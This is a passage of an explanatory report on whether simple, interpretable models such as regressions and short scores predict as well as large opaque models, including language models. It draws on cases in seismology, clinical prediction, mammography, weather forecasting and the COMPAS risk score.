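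A weak baseline also helped make a neural network famous. *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, 2018) described a network that predicts where aftershocks will occur. The researchers divided the ground around each earthquake into cubes five kilometres across and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in each one. The network, which had 13,451 adjustable weights, used 12 numbers describing that change to predict whether the cube would have an aftershock within a year. Its AUC was 0.849 on earthquakes not used in training, compared with 0.583 for the baseline, a standard criterion called Coulomb failure stress change.

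Their own figures included a much stronger competitor. The maximum change in shear stress, a single number per cube, had an AUC of 0.847. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, pointed out that the same group had published similar results for such measures in 2017. They then fitted a logistic regression with one stress measure as its only input, which has two adjustable numbers, and got an AUC of 0.85. Replacing the stress measure with distance from the rupture and the average slip along it, both in metres, raised the AUC to 0.86:

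z = 10.18 − 2.32 × log₁₀(distance) + 1.16 × log₁₀(slip)

After an earthquake with one metre of slip, the predicted probability is 0.71 for a cube 10 kilometres away and 0.33 for one 50 kilometres away. These probabilities are unrealistic, since only about 5% of the cubes that the network or the regression rated above 0.5 contained an aftershock.

Mignan and Broccardo used the same data and test, so their result is strong evidence that the network's extra weights added nothing in that case. It doesn't count against neural networks in seismology generally, as they say themselves. Human Progress' *AI predicts how many earthquake aftershocks will strike* quotes a later report in *Nature* on three deep-learning models that beat a conventional forecasting model in limited situations. The original team also disputed some of the criticism. Synced (2019) reports that when the data scientist Rajiv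 Shah faulted their methods, they questioned Shah's knowledge of earthquakes.

### Picking winners and testing at home

Researchers often try several complex models and compare the best one with a single regression. Suppose six models have the same true AUC as the regression, and chance moves each measured AUC independently with a standard error of 0.02. The highest-scoring of the six will beat the regression by about 0.025 on average (1.27 × 0.02). In practice the lead would be smaller, because chance tends to shift the measured AUCs in the same direction when models are tested on the same people.

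Citing only the best published result can also mislead readers. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of models for stroke treatment, found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.98 for machine learning and from 0.78 to 0.87 for regression. The averages were 0.81 for machine learning and 0.83 for regression, so a reader who saw only the 0.98 would wrongly conclude that machine learning did better on average.

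Testing models on the dataset used to build them can also favour a flexible model that has learned the quirks of that dataset. *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy* compares ten methods of predicting how stomach cancer will respond to treatment, using five blood markers from 738 patients. The tree ensembles had AUCs of 0.98 or more on their training data, but these fell by 0.18 to 0.20 on outside patients, while the AUC for logistic regression fell by 0.04. Using training scores exaggerates the contrast, and no careful researcher would judge a model by them. But logistic regression also had the highest AUC on the outside patients, at 0.830, compared with 0.802 for a random forest. The tests between Florida and Kentucky showed that flexible models don't always lose more performance than simple ones when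 applied elsewhere.

### Errors that favour simple models

A small study with a few hand-picked inputs gives a complex model little chance to outperform a simple one. Juković, Stošić and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, compared logistic regression with five other methods on 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. Because only 28 patients had a poor outcome, the researchers allowed each method just five inputs and fixed most of the settings in advance instead of tuning them. All six AUCs were between 0.870 and 0.885, but the researchers warn that finding no difference does not show that the methods are equivalent. Their precautions were sensible with so few patients, but the result provides almost no evidence about how well boosted trees could perform with 50 inputs and 50,000 patients.

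AUC can understate a model's practical advantage when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people will have a stroke, and a clinic can phone 1,000 people. A simple model ranks 100 of the future stroke patients just below 1,980 people who won't have a stroke, so the clinic doesn't phone those 100. A larger model moves them to the top of the list. Each now ranks above another 2% of the people who won't have a stroke. This raises the AUC by only 0.002 (0.1 × 0.02), but the clinic could reach up to 100 more stroke patients.

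Average precision is more sensitive than AUC to how well a model picks out the people at highest risk. It is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, averaged over cut-offs from strict to lenient. In the heart-attack study, where 5.7% of people had the outcome, the two leaking inputs raised the EBM's AUC by 0.05 and its average precision from 0.263 to 0.421. Without those inputs, average precision showed no large lead for complex models that AUC had missed. CatBoost scored 0.266 and logistic regression 0.260.

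The most common error is to read "no significant difference" as "equal". *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* pooled externally tested models that predict a complication of stomach surgery. The average AUC was 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.09). But only two of the six studies used machine learning. If regression's AUC is 0.775, the 95% interval for the difference gives machine learning an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. That range includes a tie, but also a lead twice the size of eCART's over NEWS.

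### How to show a match

A non-inferiority test, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it, asks whether the simple model is worse by less than the margin set in advance. Researchers test both models on the same people and calculate a confidence interval for

D = simple model's AUC − larger model's AUC

With a margin of m, the simple model is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −m. The two models are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −m and m.

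The Australian readmission study established neither a difference nor a match. Sharma and colleagues found that the four-item LACE score had an AUC 0.01 lower than logistic regression's, with a 95% interval for D from −0.046 to 0.026. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that regression is better. If the hospital had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 0.02, the data wouldn't show that LACE was good enough either, because the interval extends well below −0.02. Sharma and colleagues call the two models' performance comparable, which is fair only as a description of the estimates.

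The hospital would need far more patients to settle the question. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the standard error of D must be no more than

(margin − true shortfall) / 2.8

The standard error in the study was about 0.018. If LACE is truly as good as regression, establishing a match this close requires a standard error of 0.007, which takes nearly seven times as many patients, or about 36,000. If LACE is truly worse by 0.01, it takes about 26 times as many, or 140,000. Most clinical studies are far too small for this.

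Bin Tareaf and colleagues had a large enough sample, set a margin of 0.005 in advance, and found that the EBM was non-inferior to all nine other models, including boosted trees and two tabular foundation models. When they applied the models unchanged to 430,755 people surveyed the following year, the AUCs moved by no more than 0.002. This is among the best evidence of a match in the literature. However, the models identified people who had already had a heart attack, which is a different task from predicting one, and the foundation models were older than those that now lead the benchmarks.

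A wider margin makes it easier for a simple rule to count as matching a larger model. *Derivation and validation of a screening tool for stroke-associated sepsis* uses a margin of 0.06 AUC, 12 times as wide as 0.005. With a margin of 0.06, NEWS would have nearly counted as a match for eCART, which scored 0.066 higher at Yale. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something practical, such as a budget or a known level of noise, instead of a round number.

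### Fragile leaderboards

Large benchmarks avoid some of these problems, but the order at the top can depend on a few datasets. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared the top models on ten public leaderboards in pairs and applied three checks to whichever had the better average score:

- The effect size, which is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across datasets, must exceed 0.2.
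- The win rate, which is the share of datasets on which the model wins, must exceed 60%.
- More than 20% of the datasets must have to go before the ranking reverses.

More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. The share ranged from 39% on a test of language models to 75% on one of the time-series leaderboards. On the three parts of TabArena, it was between 58% and 61%.

The figure for TabArena's numerical outcomes is less informative than the others. Oh averaged raw errors, so a table with outcomes in the thousands counts for much more than one with outcomes below ten. If one of 13 tables determines the whole average, the effect size is 1/√13 = 0.28, the same as the average Oh found there. TabArena's own rankings don't have this problem, because they use Elo. The 61% for yes-or-no outcomes is more reliable, since AUC has the same scale on every table.

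On the language-model test that Oh examined most closely, failures were most common among the top ten models and became rarer as lower-ranked models were added. Regression's low position could therefore still be reliable even if the ranking at the top is fragile. On the nine TabArena tasks listed earlier, the EBM passes all three checks against logistic regression. Its effect size is 0.66, it wins on eight of the nine tasks, and its lead disappears only when its five best tasks are removed.

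### The design of a fair comparison

- Before testing, name the decision that the model will inform, and set a margin that fits it.
- Use only inputs that staff will have when they make the decision, and give every model the same ones. If the larger model can use extra data, run a second comparison that includes them.
- Compare the larger model with current practice, a short rule, a well-prepared regression and an additive model. Tune all the models with equal care.
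- Separate the test data before filling gaps or choosing inputs. Then test the finished models, unchanged, on later cases and in another place.
- Recruit enough people to detect a difference as small as the margin. *powerROC* (2025) describes a free tool that calculates the number for AUC.
- Report a confidence interval for the difference between the models. If the data come from several hospitals or courts, use a method that allows for similarities within each one, such as the non-inferiority test in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026).
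- Report calibration, net benefit and the number of cases caught at the capacity staff actually have, as well as AUC.
- Publish the code and the results for every model and dataset tried.

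## Where do large opaque models predict better?

Large opaque models do best when the input is something a simple model can't use directly, such as an X-ray, a doctor's note or the state of the atmosphere. When the data is already in a table, language models have usually predicted worse than an ordinary regression, although many of the published tests used models now more than a year old.

### Asking a language model directly

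*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to test 15 language models. Each model received a written description of a patient and estimated how likely each of seven outcomes was. The paper also tested six standard methods on the same task, including logistic regression and boosted trees. The table shows AUCs for five of the outcomes in the older of the paper's two datasets.

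| Outcome | Logistic regression | Best standard method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.523 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of arrival | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.646 |

Regression with default settings beat every language model on all five. Across all seven outcomes, only one language-model score was higher than the best standard method's. A Gemini model had an average precision of 0.854 for early intensive care, compared with 0.847 for a random forest, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

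On readmission, 13 of the 15 language models scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. This could happen if patients who died in hospital counted as not readmitted. More than a quarter of the patients died, so a model that gave the sickest patients the highest chance of readmission would have ranked many of those who died near the top. A regression trained on the hospital's own records would learn the pattern in them, whatever its cause.

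The language models predicted poorly even when they could read a table. *EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) tested 20 of them on questions about patient records. On made-up records, Gemini 2.5 correctly answered 98% of one set of look-up questions and all of the arithmetic ones. But no model had an AUC above 0.59 for predicting death or 0.57 for predicting disease. These AUCs were calculated from yes-or-no answers, which discard any finer ranking the models could have given. Each is also based on only 100 questions, so it could be off by about 0.1 either way. *EHRStruct* is therefore weaker evidence than *REACT-LLM*.

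The newest systems in those two benchmarks were Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. Results from 2026 are more mixed. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical language model that predicts without training on the task. It had an AUC of 0.926 for death in hospital. For readmission, it did about as well as models trained on local patients, all of which scored between 0.65 and 0.69. Boosted trees beat it by 0.064 at predicting which emergency patients would be admitted.

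In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Sol how long patients with five kinds of cancer would live, and compared its predictions with those of random survival forests, a version of random forests that predicts the time until an event. For prostate cancer patients in one of the two cohorts, the language model's average error was 5.5 years and the forest's was 6.6 years. But the forest ranked those patients better, scoring 0.82 on a survival version of AUC, compared with the language model's 0.75.

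A model can have a smaller average error than another and still rank patients less accurately. Suppose two patients live for two and four years. A model that predicts 3.5 and 3 years is off by 1.25 years on average but puts the patients in the wrong order, while one that predicts 0.5 and 2 years is off by 1.75 years but puts them in the right order. The first model might be more useful to a patient asking how long she has to live, and the second to a hospital choosing whom to treat first. The forests ranked patients better for every cancer in both cohorts.

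GPT-5.6-Sol appears to be the newest general-purpose model with a published test against regression on structured records. There seem to be no such tests yet of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so published evidence doesn't show whether the best current models still lose to regression on these records.

### A win on small samples

The best result for a language model comes from a study of children with diabetes. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Cedar, a system in which a language model reads 18 months of a child's records and predicts complications at 24 months. For type 2 diabetes, Cedar's AUC averaged 0.815 over seven outcomes, compared with 0.700 for standard machine-learning models trained on the same hospital's patients.

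That 11-point gap overstates Cedar's advantage, because the 0.700 includes the weaker trained models. Against the best trained model for each outcome, Cedar's lead ranged from 0.21 for abnormal blood fats to 0.01 for managing without insulin. Only the lead on blood fats was clearly larger than the uncertainty. In children with type 1 diabetes, logistic regression predicted high blood pressure slightly better than Cedar did (0.688 against 0.666).

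A very short rule, which predicts that each child will stay in the last recorded state, also did well. For example, if a child's blood fats were abnormal at the last check, the rule predicts that they will be abnormal at 24 months. Cedar beat this rule on six of the seven type 2 outcomes, by 0.035 to 0.083 in AUC. The rule's average AUC must therefore have been at least 0.74, higher than the trained models' average. Those models had few children to learn from, and many children had no recent measurement of the outcome. Part of Cedar's lead therefore reflects how badly the trained models did, and a fairer comparison would be with a regression built around the last recorded state.

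Cedar still beat the rule on most outcomes, and it needs no training data. It costs about ten cents per patient, far more than a trained model but little compared with a clinic visit. In Palacios and colleagues' tests on adults in intensive care, Cedar predicted death within a year better than every other model, but it did worse than trained models at predicting readmission and death in hospital.

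### Long patient histories

A hospital record can contain thousands of dated codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. The simple way to condense the record is to count how often each code appears. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) tested condensing it with a language model instead. They used 6,739 patients and 15 prediction tasks from EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of Stanford records.

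For the 80-year-old patient from the start of this report, the program would replace each code with its description and write a list with one item per line, such as "Haemoglobin (g/dL): 11" and "Emergency admission". The language model then processes the list. The researchers keep the numbers it computes internally as a fixed-length summary, called an embedding, rather than asking it for an answer. Patients with similar records should get similar embeddings. A logistic regression then learns from past patients how much weight to give each number in the embedding.

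The table compares this method's average AUCs with those of two others. CLMBR is a transformer trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, and the count-based model gives the counts to boosted trees.

| Model | Stays, readmission, intensive care | Abnormal lab results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray findings | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and boosted trees | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.777 |
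| Language-model embedding | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| CLMBR | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.707 | 0.713 | 0.769 |
| Embedding and CLMBR together | 0.821 | 0.864 | 0.736 | 0.731 | 0.788 |

Counting codes worked as well as either neural network alone. Combining the two networks' numbers raised the average about one point above that of the counts, which is within the uncertainty. The language model took nearly 22 hours to encode the benchmark, compared with six minutes for CLMBR.

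One possible reason for the embedding's lower score in the first column is that the text lists keep only the most recent occurrence of each code to fit the model's input limit. The 80-year-old's two emergency admissions would appear as one, losing the count of past admissions needed to predict readmission.

The embedding did best against the counts when there were few examples to learn from. With very few labelled patients, it significantly beat the counts on eight of the 15 tasks and lost on none. With all the data, it won on two and lost on three. Like Cedar, it has an advantage when a hospital wants to predict something rare or new, because the language model has already learned from its training text that, for example, kidney disease and high potassium tend to occur together.

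In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) compared count-based models with a method in which one language model summarizes each health record and a second classifies the summary. The count-based models had the highest AUC on five of eight EHRSHOT tasks, and the summary method had the highest on the other three. The language models that wrote the summaries had 8 and 14 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025.

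Gao and colleagues recommend count-based models partly for their simplicity, but only the inputs are simple. The models that use the counts, boosted trees and a tabular foundation model, are both opaque. The EHRSHOT results therefore show that a compute-intensive way of processing the record isn't clearly better than using counts, but they don't show how well an interpretable model would do with the same counts.

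Networks trained on sequences of events may have a larger advantage when models are used at hospitals they weren't trained on. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) compares one such network with logistic regression and boosted trees, using average precision. For predicting high blood pressure at the hospital group where the models were trained, the event model scored 0.558, the trees 0.560 and regression 0.524. On patients from Boston, the event model scored 0.422, the trees 0.335 and regression 0.266. Models trained at a second hospital group showed the same pattern. For high potassium, the event model was ahead even at the first group's own hospitals, with 0.074 against 0.047 for the trees. In the move between Florida and Kentucky, by contrast, boosted trees retained their performance no better than simple models did.

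### Free-text notes

Clinical notes contain facts missing from tabular data, so a model that can use them may have more information than one that can't. In *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks*, Alba, Xue and colleagues (2024) predicted six postoperative complications from 84,875 notes written before surgery. They report that language models beat older methods of turning words into numbers by up to 38.3 points of AUC.

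That figure compares the best language model for predicting death within 30 days, which had an AUC of 0.862, with the worst older method, which had 0.479 and did no better than guessing. The best older method, GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, scored 0.818, or 4.4 points below the language model. The gap was between 2.5 and 5.3 points for pneumonia, blood clots in the legs, kidney injury and delirium. Further training on the hospital's own notes and outcomes improved the language models by a few more points.

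Gains of this size would matter to a surgical team, but they don't show that the team needs a language model. The notes averaged nine words and described the planned operation. A regression with one weight for each word or type of operation might capture much of the same information, but the study didn't test one. None of the models received the patient's age, test results or other illnesses, which surgeons already know, so the study can't show how much the notes would add to those facts.

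Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, combined clinical notes and measurements into one text and trained language models on it. For 1,516 people with kidney transplants, these models predicted the loss of the new kidney better than a German transplant centre's boosted trees. This is a harder test than most because the centre was already using the trees and the test cases came later than the training cases. Some of the gain may still come from the contents of the notes, which boosted trees can't use until they are converted into numbers.

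### Images and storms

A regression can learn very little from the pixels of an image. A mammogram has millions of them, and the brightness of any one pixel means nothing by itself. If the patient stands a centimetre to the left, the same tumour falls on different pixels. A neural network learns to detect edges and textures wherever they occur, and then combinations of them.

The strongest evidence that opaque models help patients comes from a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening (Hernström and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*). A neural network scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. For a similar number of other women, two radiologists read every scan without the network.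 Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the network and 5.0 without it. The false alarm rates were 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the network group.

Finding more cancers is only useful if some of them would have caused harm. A later report from the trial counted 82 cancers that appeared between screenings in the network's group and 93 in the other. The difference favors the network but could easily be due to chance. The trial also compared the network with radiologists rather than with a simple model, since no simple model could have read the scans.

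Weather forecasting has similarly dense inputs, with measurements of wind, pressure and temperature at many heights across the globe. Google DeepMind published a hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day can be enough to evacuate a town. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) reports that through early September the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Its predictions of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

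These are large gains, but the standard forecasting models are also enormous and simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. The hurricane results show that a network trained on past weather can beat such a simulation, but they don't show that it can beat a short rule.

### Heart attacks that doctors missed

Complex models can also help with ordinary medical records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They combined boosted trees and a lasso into a model that predicts from a patient's records whether a test would find a heart attack. They then looked for patients on whom the model and the doctors disagreed.

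Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk, and these tests were rarely useful. They also sent home patients whom the model rated high-risk, many of whom later had heart attacks or died. Money alone doesn't easily explain both errors, because a hospital that profits from tests should overtest everyone.

A doctor might have good reasons for testing or not testing a patient that aren't in the records, such as how ill the patient looks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared patients who arrived on shifts when doctors tested more people with those who arrived on other shifts. Patients don't choose their shift, so the two groups should be similar. The comparison supported their conclusion that doctors were testing the wrong people.

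They also found suggestive evidence that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A patient whose risk comes from a combination of less striking facts is easier to miss. This is a weakness of short rules that people apply from memory. But like the New York bail study, this study compared the complex model with human judgement, so its findings don't show that a regression using many facts would miss the same patients.

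### Large models that build small ones

A hospital can use a large model to read notes and prepare the facts, then use a small model that people can follow to make the prediction. How much of the result stays opaque depends on what the large model does.

In the most transparent version, a language model reads each note and fills in columns that people have chosen, such as "lives alone: yes". A points score or regression then makes the prediction from those columns. How the language model reads the note remains opaque, but a nurse can check each entry against the note, and the prediction step is as readable as an ordinary score.

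A language model's reading mistakes weaken the prediction. Suppose 30% of patients live alone, and 30% of them return to hospital within a month, compared with 15% of everyone else. If the model gets this fact wrong for one patient in ten, 27% of the patients it marks as living alone will return, compared with 16% of the others. The new column then shows a gap of 11 points instead of 15, about a quarter less than an accurate column would show.

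Zambrano Chaves and colleagues used this method for one of their two groups of cancer patients. A language model extracted facts from doctors' notes, and survival forests trained on those facts ranked patients better than GPT-5.6-Sol did with the same facts. The forests were opaque too, but a Cox regression could have used the same facts. But extracted facts don't always help. Palacios and colleagues had a language model extract facts about children's social circumstances from social workers' notes, and adding them didn't improve any model's predictions for any outcome.

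A second version uses embeddings, as on EHRSHOT. The final model is simple but its inputs are unreadable, as with Revolut's PRAGMA. In *Reciprocal Co-Training*, Tian, Kitessa and colleagues (2026) went further by training two opaque models together, a language model and a random forest, with each learning from the other's output. For predicting relapses of multiple sclerosis, the forest's AUC rose from 0.686 to 0.721 when it received the language model's numbers as well as the original facts. The test group had only about 440 patients and the higher figure comes from a single run, so the true gain could be much smaller.

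The large model can instead write the rule and then play no part in the predictions. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, do this in several steps:

1. A program summarises the training data, including which facts seem to predict the outcome.
2. A language model suggests thresholds from medical knowledge, such as an age of 65 or a systolic blood pressure below 90.
3. The language model writes a short computer program that combines such conditions, either as if-then branches or as a points score.
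4. The system runs the program on past patients and reports its errors, and the language model makes small changes.
5. The system keeps every valid version and uses held-back cases to choose one.

Xu and colleagues report that the finished programs predicted about as well as the best standard methods on several medical datasets, and did particularly well when there were few patients or the outcome was rare. The finished programs contain nothing opaque, and a hospital could run them without the language model. Only the reasons for trying one program rather than another remain hidden, and those matter less because doctors can judge the program itself.

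Unlike CORELS, which produced the three-rule list for Broward County, this method doesn't prove that no better rule exists. But CORELS can only choose from conditions someone has already prepared, whereas a language model can propose new ones. An analyst could combine the two by letting the language model suggest conditions and CORELS find the best list. Large models can also prepare inputs for other large models. *TabFM* (2026) reports that its tabular foundation model improved when a language model designed extra columns for each dataset, although the final prediction still comes from a network with 400 million weights.

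### New inputs or a more complex model?

A new system often brings in more data and a more complicated model at the same time. To find out which of them helped, researchers need four results instead of two. Suppose a hospital gets these AUCs:

| | Old inputs | Old inputs and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Complex model | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Replacing the old simple model with the new complex one, which also uses the notes, adds ten points. If the hospital first gives the notes to the simple model, they add six points, and switching to the complex model adds the other four. If it switches models first, the switch adds two points and the notes add eight, because the complex model makes better use of them. Either way, most of the gain comes from the notes, and the hospital could get six of the ten points while keeping a readable model.

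Few studies publish all four results. eCART has no published result for a simple model with the new inputs. Hegselmann and colleagues came closer with a test on UK Biobank records. The language model's embedding had an average AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.736 for CLMBR. CLMBR could process only 16% of the codes in those records, while the language model could process a description of any code. When the researchers limited the language model to the codes CLMBR could process, its AUC fell to 0.743, so about half of its lead came from using more of the record.

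In the benchmark of surgical patients, the transformer and regression used the same inputs, and the transformer scored one to three points higher. The language models in *REACT-LLM* also had the same inputs as regression, but they did worse. Complex models can gain much more on some tabular datasets, as they did on the home-equity loans, but on clinical records most of the large gains have come with new information.

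Giving a model more information doesn't always improve its predictions. Palacios and colleagues gave a language model only the past measurements and diagnoses that define each outcome, and its AUC averaged 0.79. Adding everything else in the record, including other test results, drugs and social circumstances, changed the AUC by less than two points when the history was complete. The extra information helped mainly when recent measurements were missing.

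Researchers can't directly record an image's useful features in a table, but they can look for the feature a network has found and measure it separately, as Rudin's team did with breast asymmetry in mammograms. With that measurement, a much simpler model could achieve most of the gain that had seemed to come from complexity.

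## Is a simple model easier to check, fairer or harder to game?

A readable model makes mistakes easier to find, but mostly for people who have the time and knowledge to study it. A readable model isn't automatically fairer than an opaque one, and publishing a short rule can make it easier to game. These points matter most when two models predict equally well.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients.

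Their reason came from a less accurate program that wrote if-then rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the team thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma often went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

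The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They worried more about patterns they hadn't found. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 of the project's patients. It predicted slightly better than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846, and its curves showed the asthma pattern again. The curves also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had missed. Another curve showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal readings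 as zero.

Testing on held-back patients can't expose the asthma problem, because the asthma patients among them received the same intensive care. A model that has learned the pattern will score better on the test. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer but must be corrected before it is used to guide treatment.

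The asthma case is weaker evidence against opaque models than it first appears, because a team can change "asthma" from no to yes in thousands of records and see whether an opaque model's predicted risk falls. With 46 inputs, the team could test every input and all 1,035 pairs. But an opaque model can also combine five or six inputs, and nobody can test every such combination. The additive model contains only its curves and ten pairs of inputs, so doctors can look at all of it. They still need to recognise which patterns are false. Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether a jump in risk at age 86 was real, a result of how doctors treat very old patients, or a quirk of the model.

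### The wrong answer to question 19

In July 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, citing a high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Rodríguez, imprisoned for a murder committed at 16, had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) traces the score to an error on question 19, where the evaluator ticked "yes" instead of "no" for whether the prisoner appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues".

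Because the company kept its weights secret, Rodríguez couldn't tell whether the mistake mattered. He compared results with other prisoners and found one whose answers differed only on question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when staff changed that answer to "no". A coordinator at the prison agreed that Rodríguez's answer was wrong, but nobody corrected the score before his next hearing. The board granted him parole anyway, and The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports that he left prison in mid-May 2017.

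The obstacle here was the formula's secrecy rather than its complexity. A formula in which one answer can change the score by seven points may well be short, and if Rodríguez had known the weights, he could have shown the effect of that answer in minutes. That might not have been enough, since the prison admitted the mistake and still didn't fix it.

Rudin argues that long questionnaires make such errors likely. If staff get 1% of answers wrong, a form with 130 questions has this chance of containing at least one mistake:

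1 − 0.99^130 = 73%

For a three-item score, the chance of at least one mistake is 3%. But many mistakes on a long form like COMPAS's change nothing, especially if its owner is right that the main risk score uses only six inputs, while a single mistake in a short score can matter a great deal. In the Kentucky points score, recording two prior arrests as three raises the predicted risk from 27% to 50%. The main protection against such mistakes is that a defendant can check three facts much more easily than 130.

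### Do people use a readable model better?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. In the first experiment, the regression had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. The two versions made almost identical predictions, so any difference in people's answers came from what was on the screen.

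People who saw the two-input model and its weights were best at working out what it would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without weights. But on ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's predicted price.

The researchers also made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The regression added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the regression's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

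The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the weights made no significant difference. In the fourth, the weights again made people worse at correcting the model, unless they saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them.

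The participants were ordinary people pricing apartments, so doctors or judges might behave differently. Every version of the model was a regression, so the experiments tested the effect of showing the weights, not of replacing an opaque model with a simple one. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights, which they say would have been much harder with an opaque model. Readable weights helped people who were looking for flaws but hindered those making one estimate after another. The pneumonia team also found its problem in a project meeting, not while treating patients.

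### Explanations added afterwards

The owner of an opaque model can keep it and add an explanation, often by fitting a simpler model to its predictions. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, the owner could use it instead. For example, if a lender refuses 1,000 people and the simpler model agrees with 90% of the refusals, it would have approved the other 100 applicants, so it doesn't explain why they were refused.

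An explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different variables. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear model could therefore give weight to race even if the COMPAS formula doesn't use it.

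The best reply is that some explanations are exact, however complicated the model. A lender can rerun the original model on a slightly altered application and tell the applicant, for example, that two fewer late payments would have led to approval. That may help the applicant more than a page of the model's weights. Rodríguez worked out something similar by hand when he compared forms with other prisoners.

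This kind of explanation covers one person at a time, and the lender chooses which of the many possible changes to mention. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, cite evidence that the necessary changes can be harder for some groups to make than for others, even when the model is about equally accurate for both. The reply is most persuasive when the opaque model predicts better, because a partial explanation may then be acceptable in exchange for fewer mistakes. If a readable model predicts as well, the lender can run the same test on it and also show the applicant the whole formula.

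Some researchers use readable rules for some cases and an opaque model for the rest. In an example from Jabbar Zare and colleagues, based on the COMPAS data, the rules apply only to people aged 24 or over, so a random forest decides every younger person's case. In tests on three datasets, they found that such models could send some demographic groups to the opaque part much more often than others. Training the models to limit this gap reduced it substantially with little loss of accuracy.

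### A theorem about simplicity and fairness

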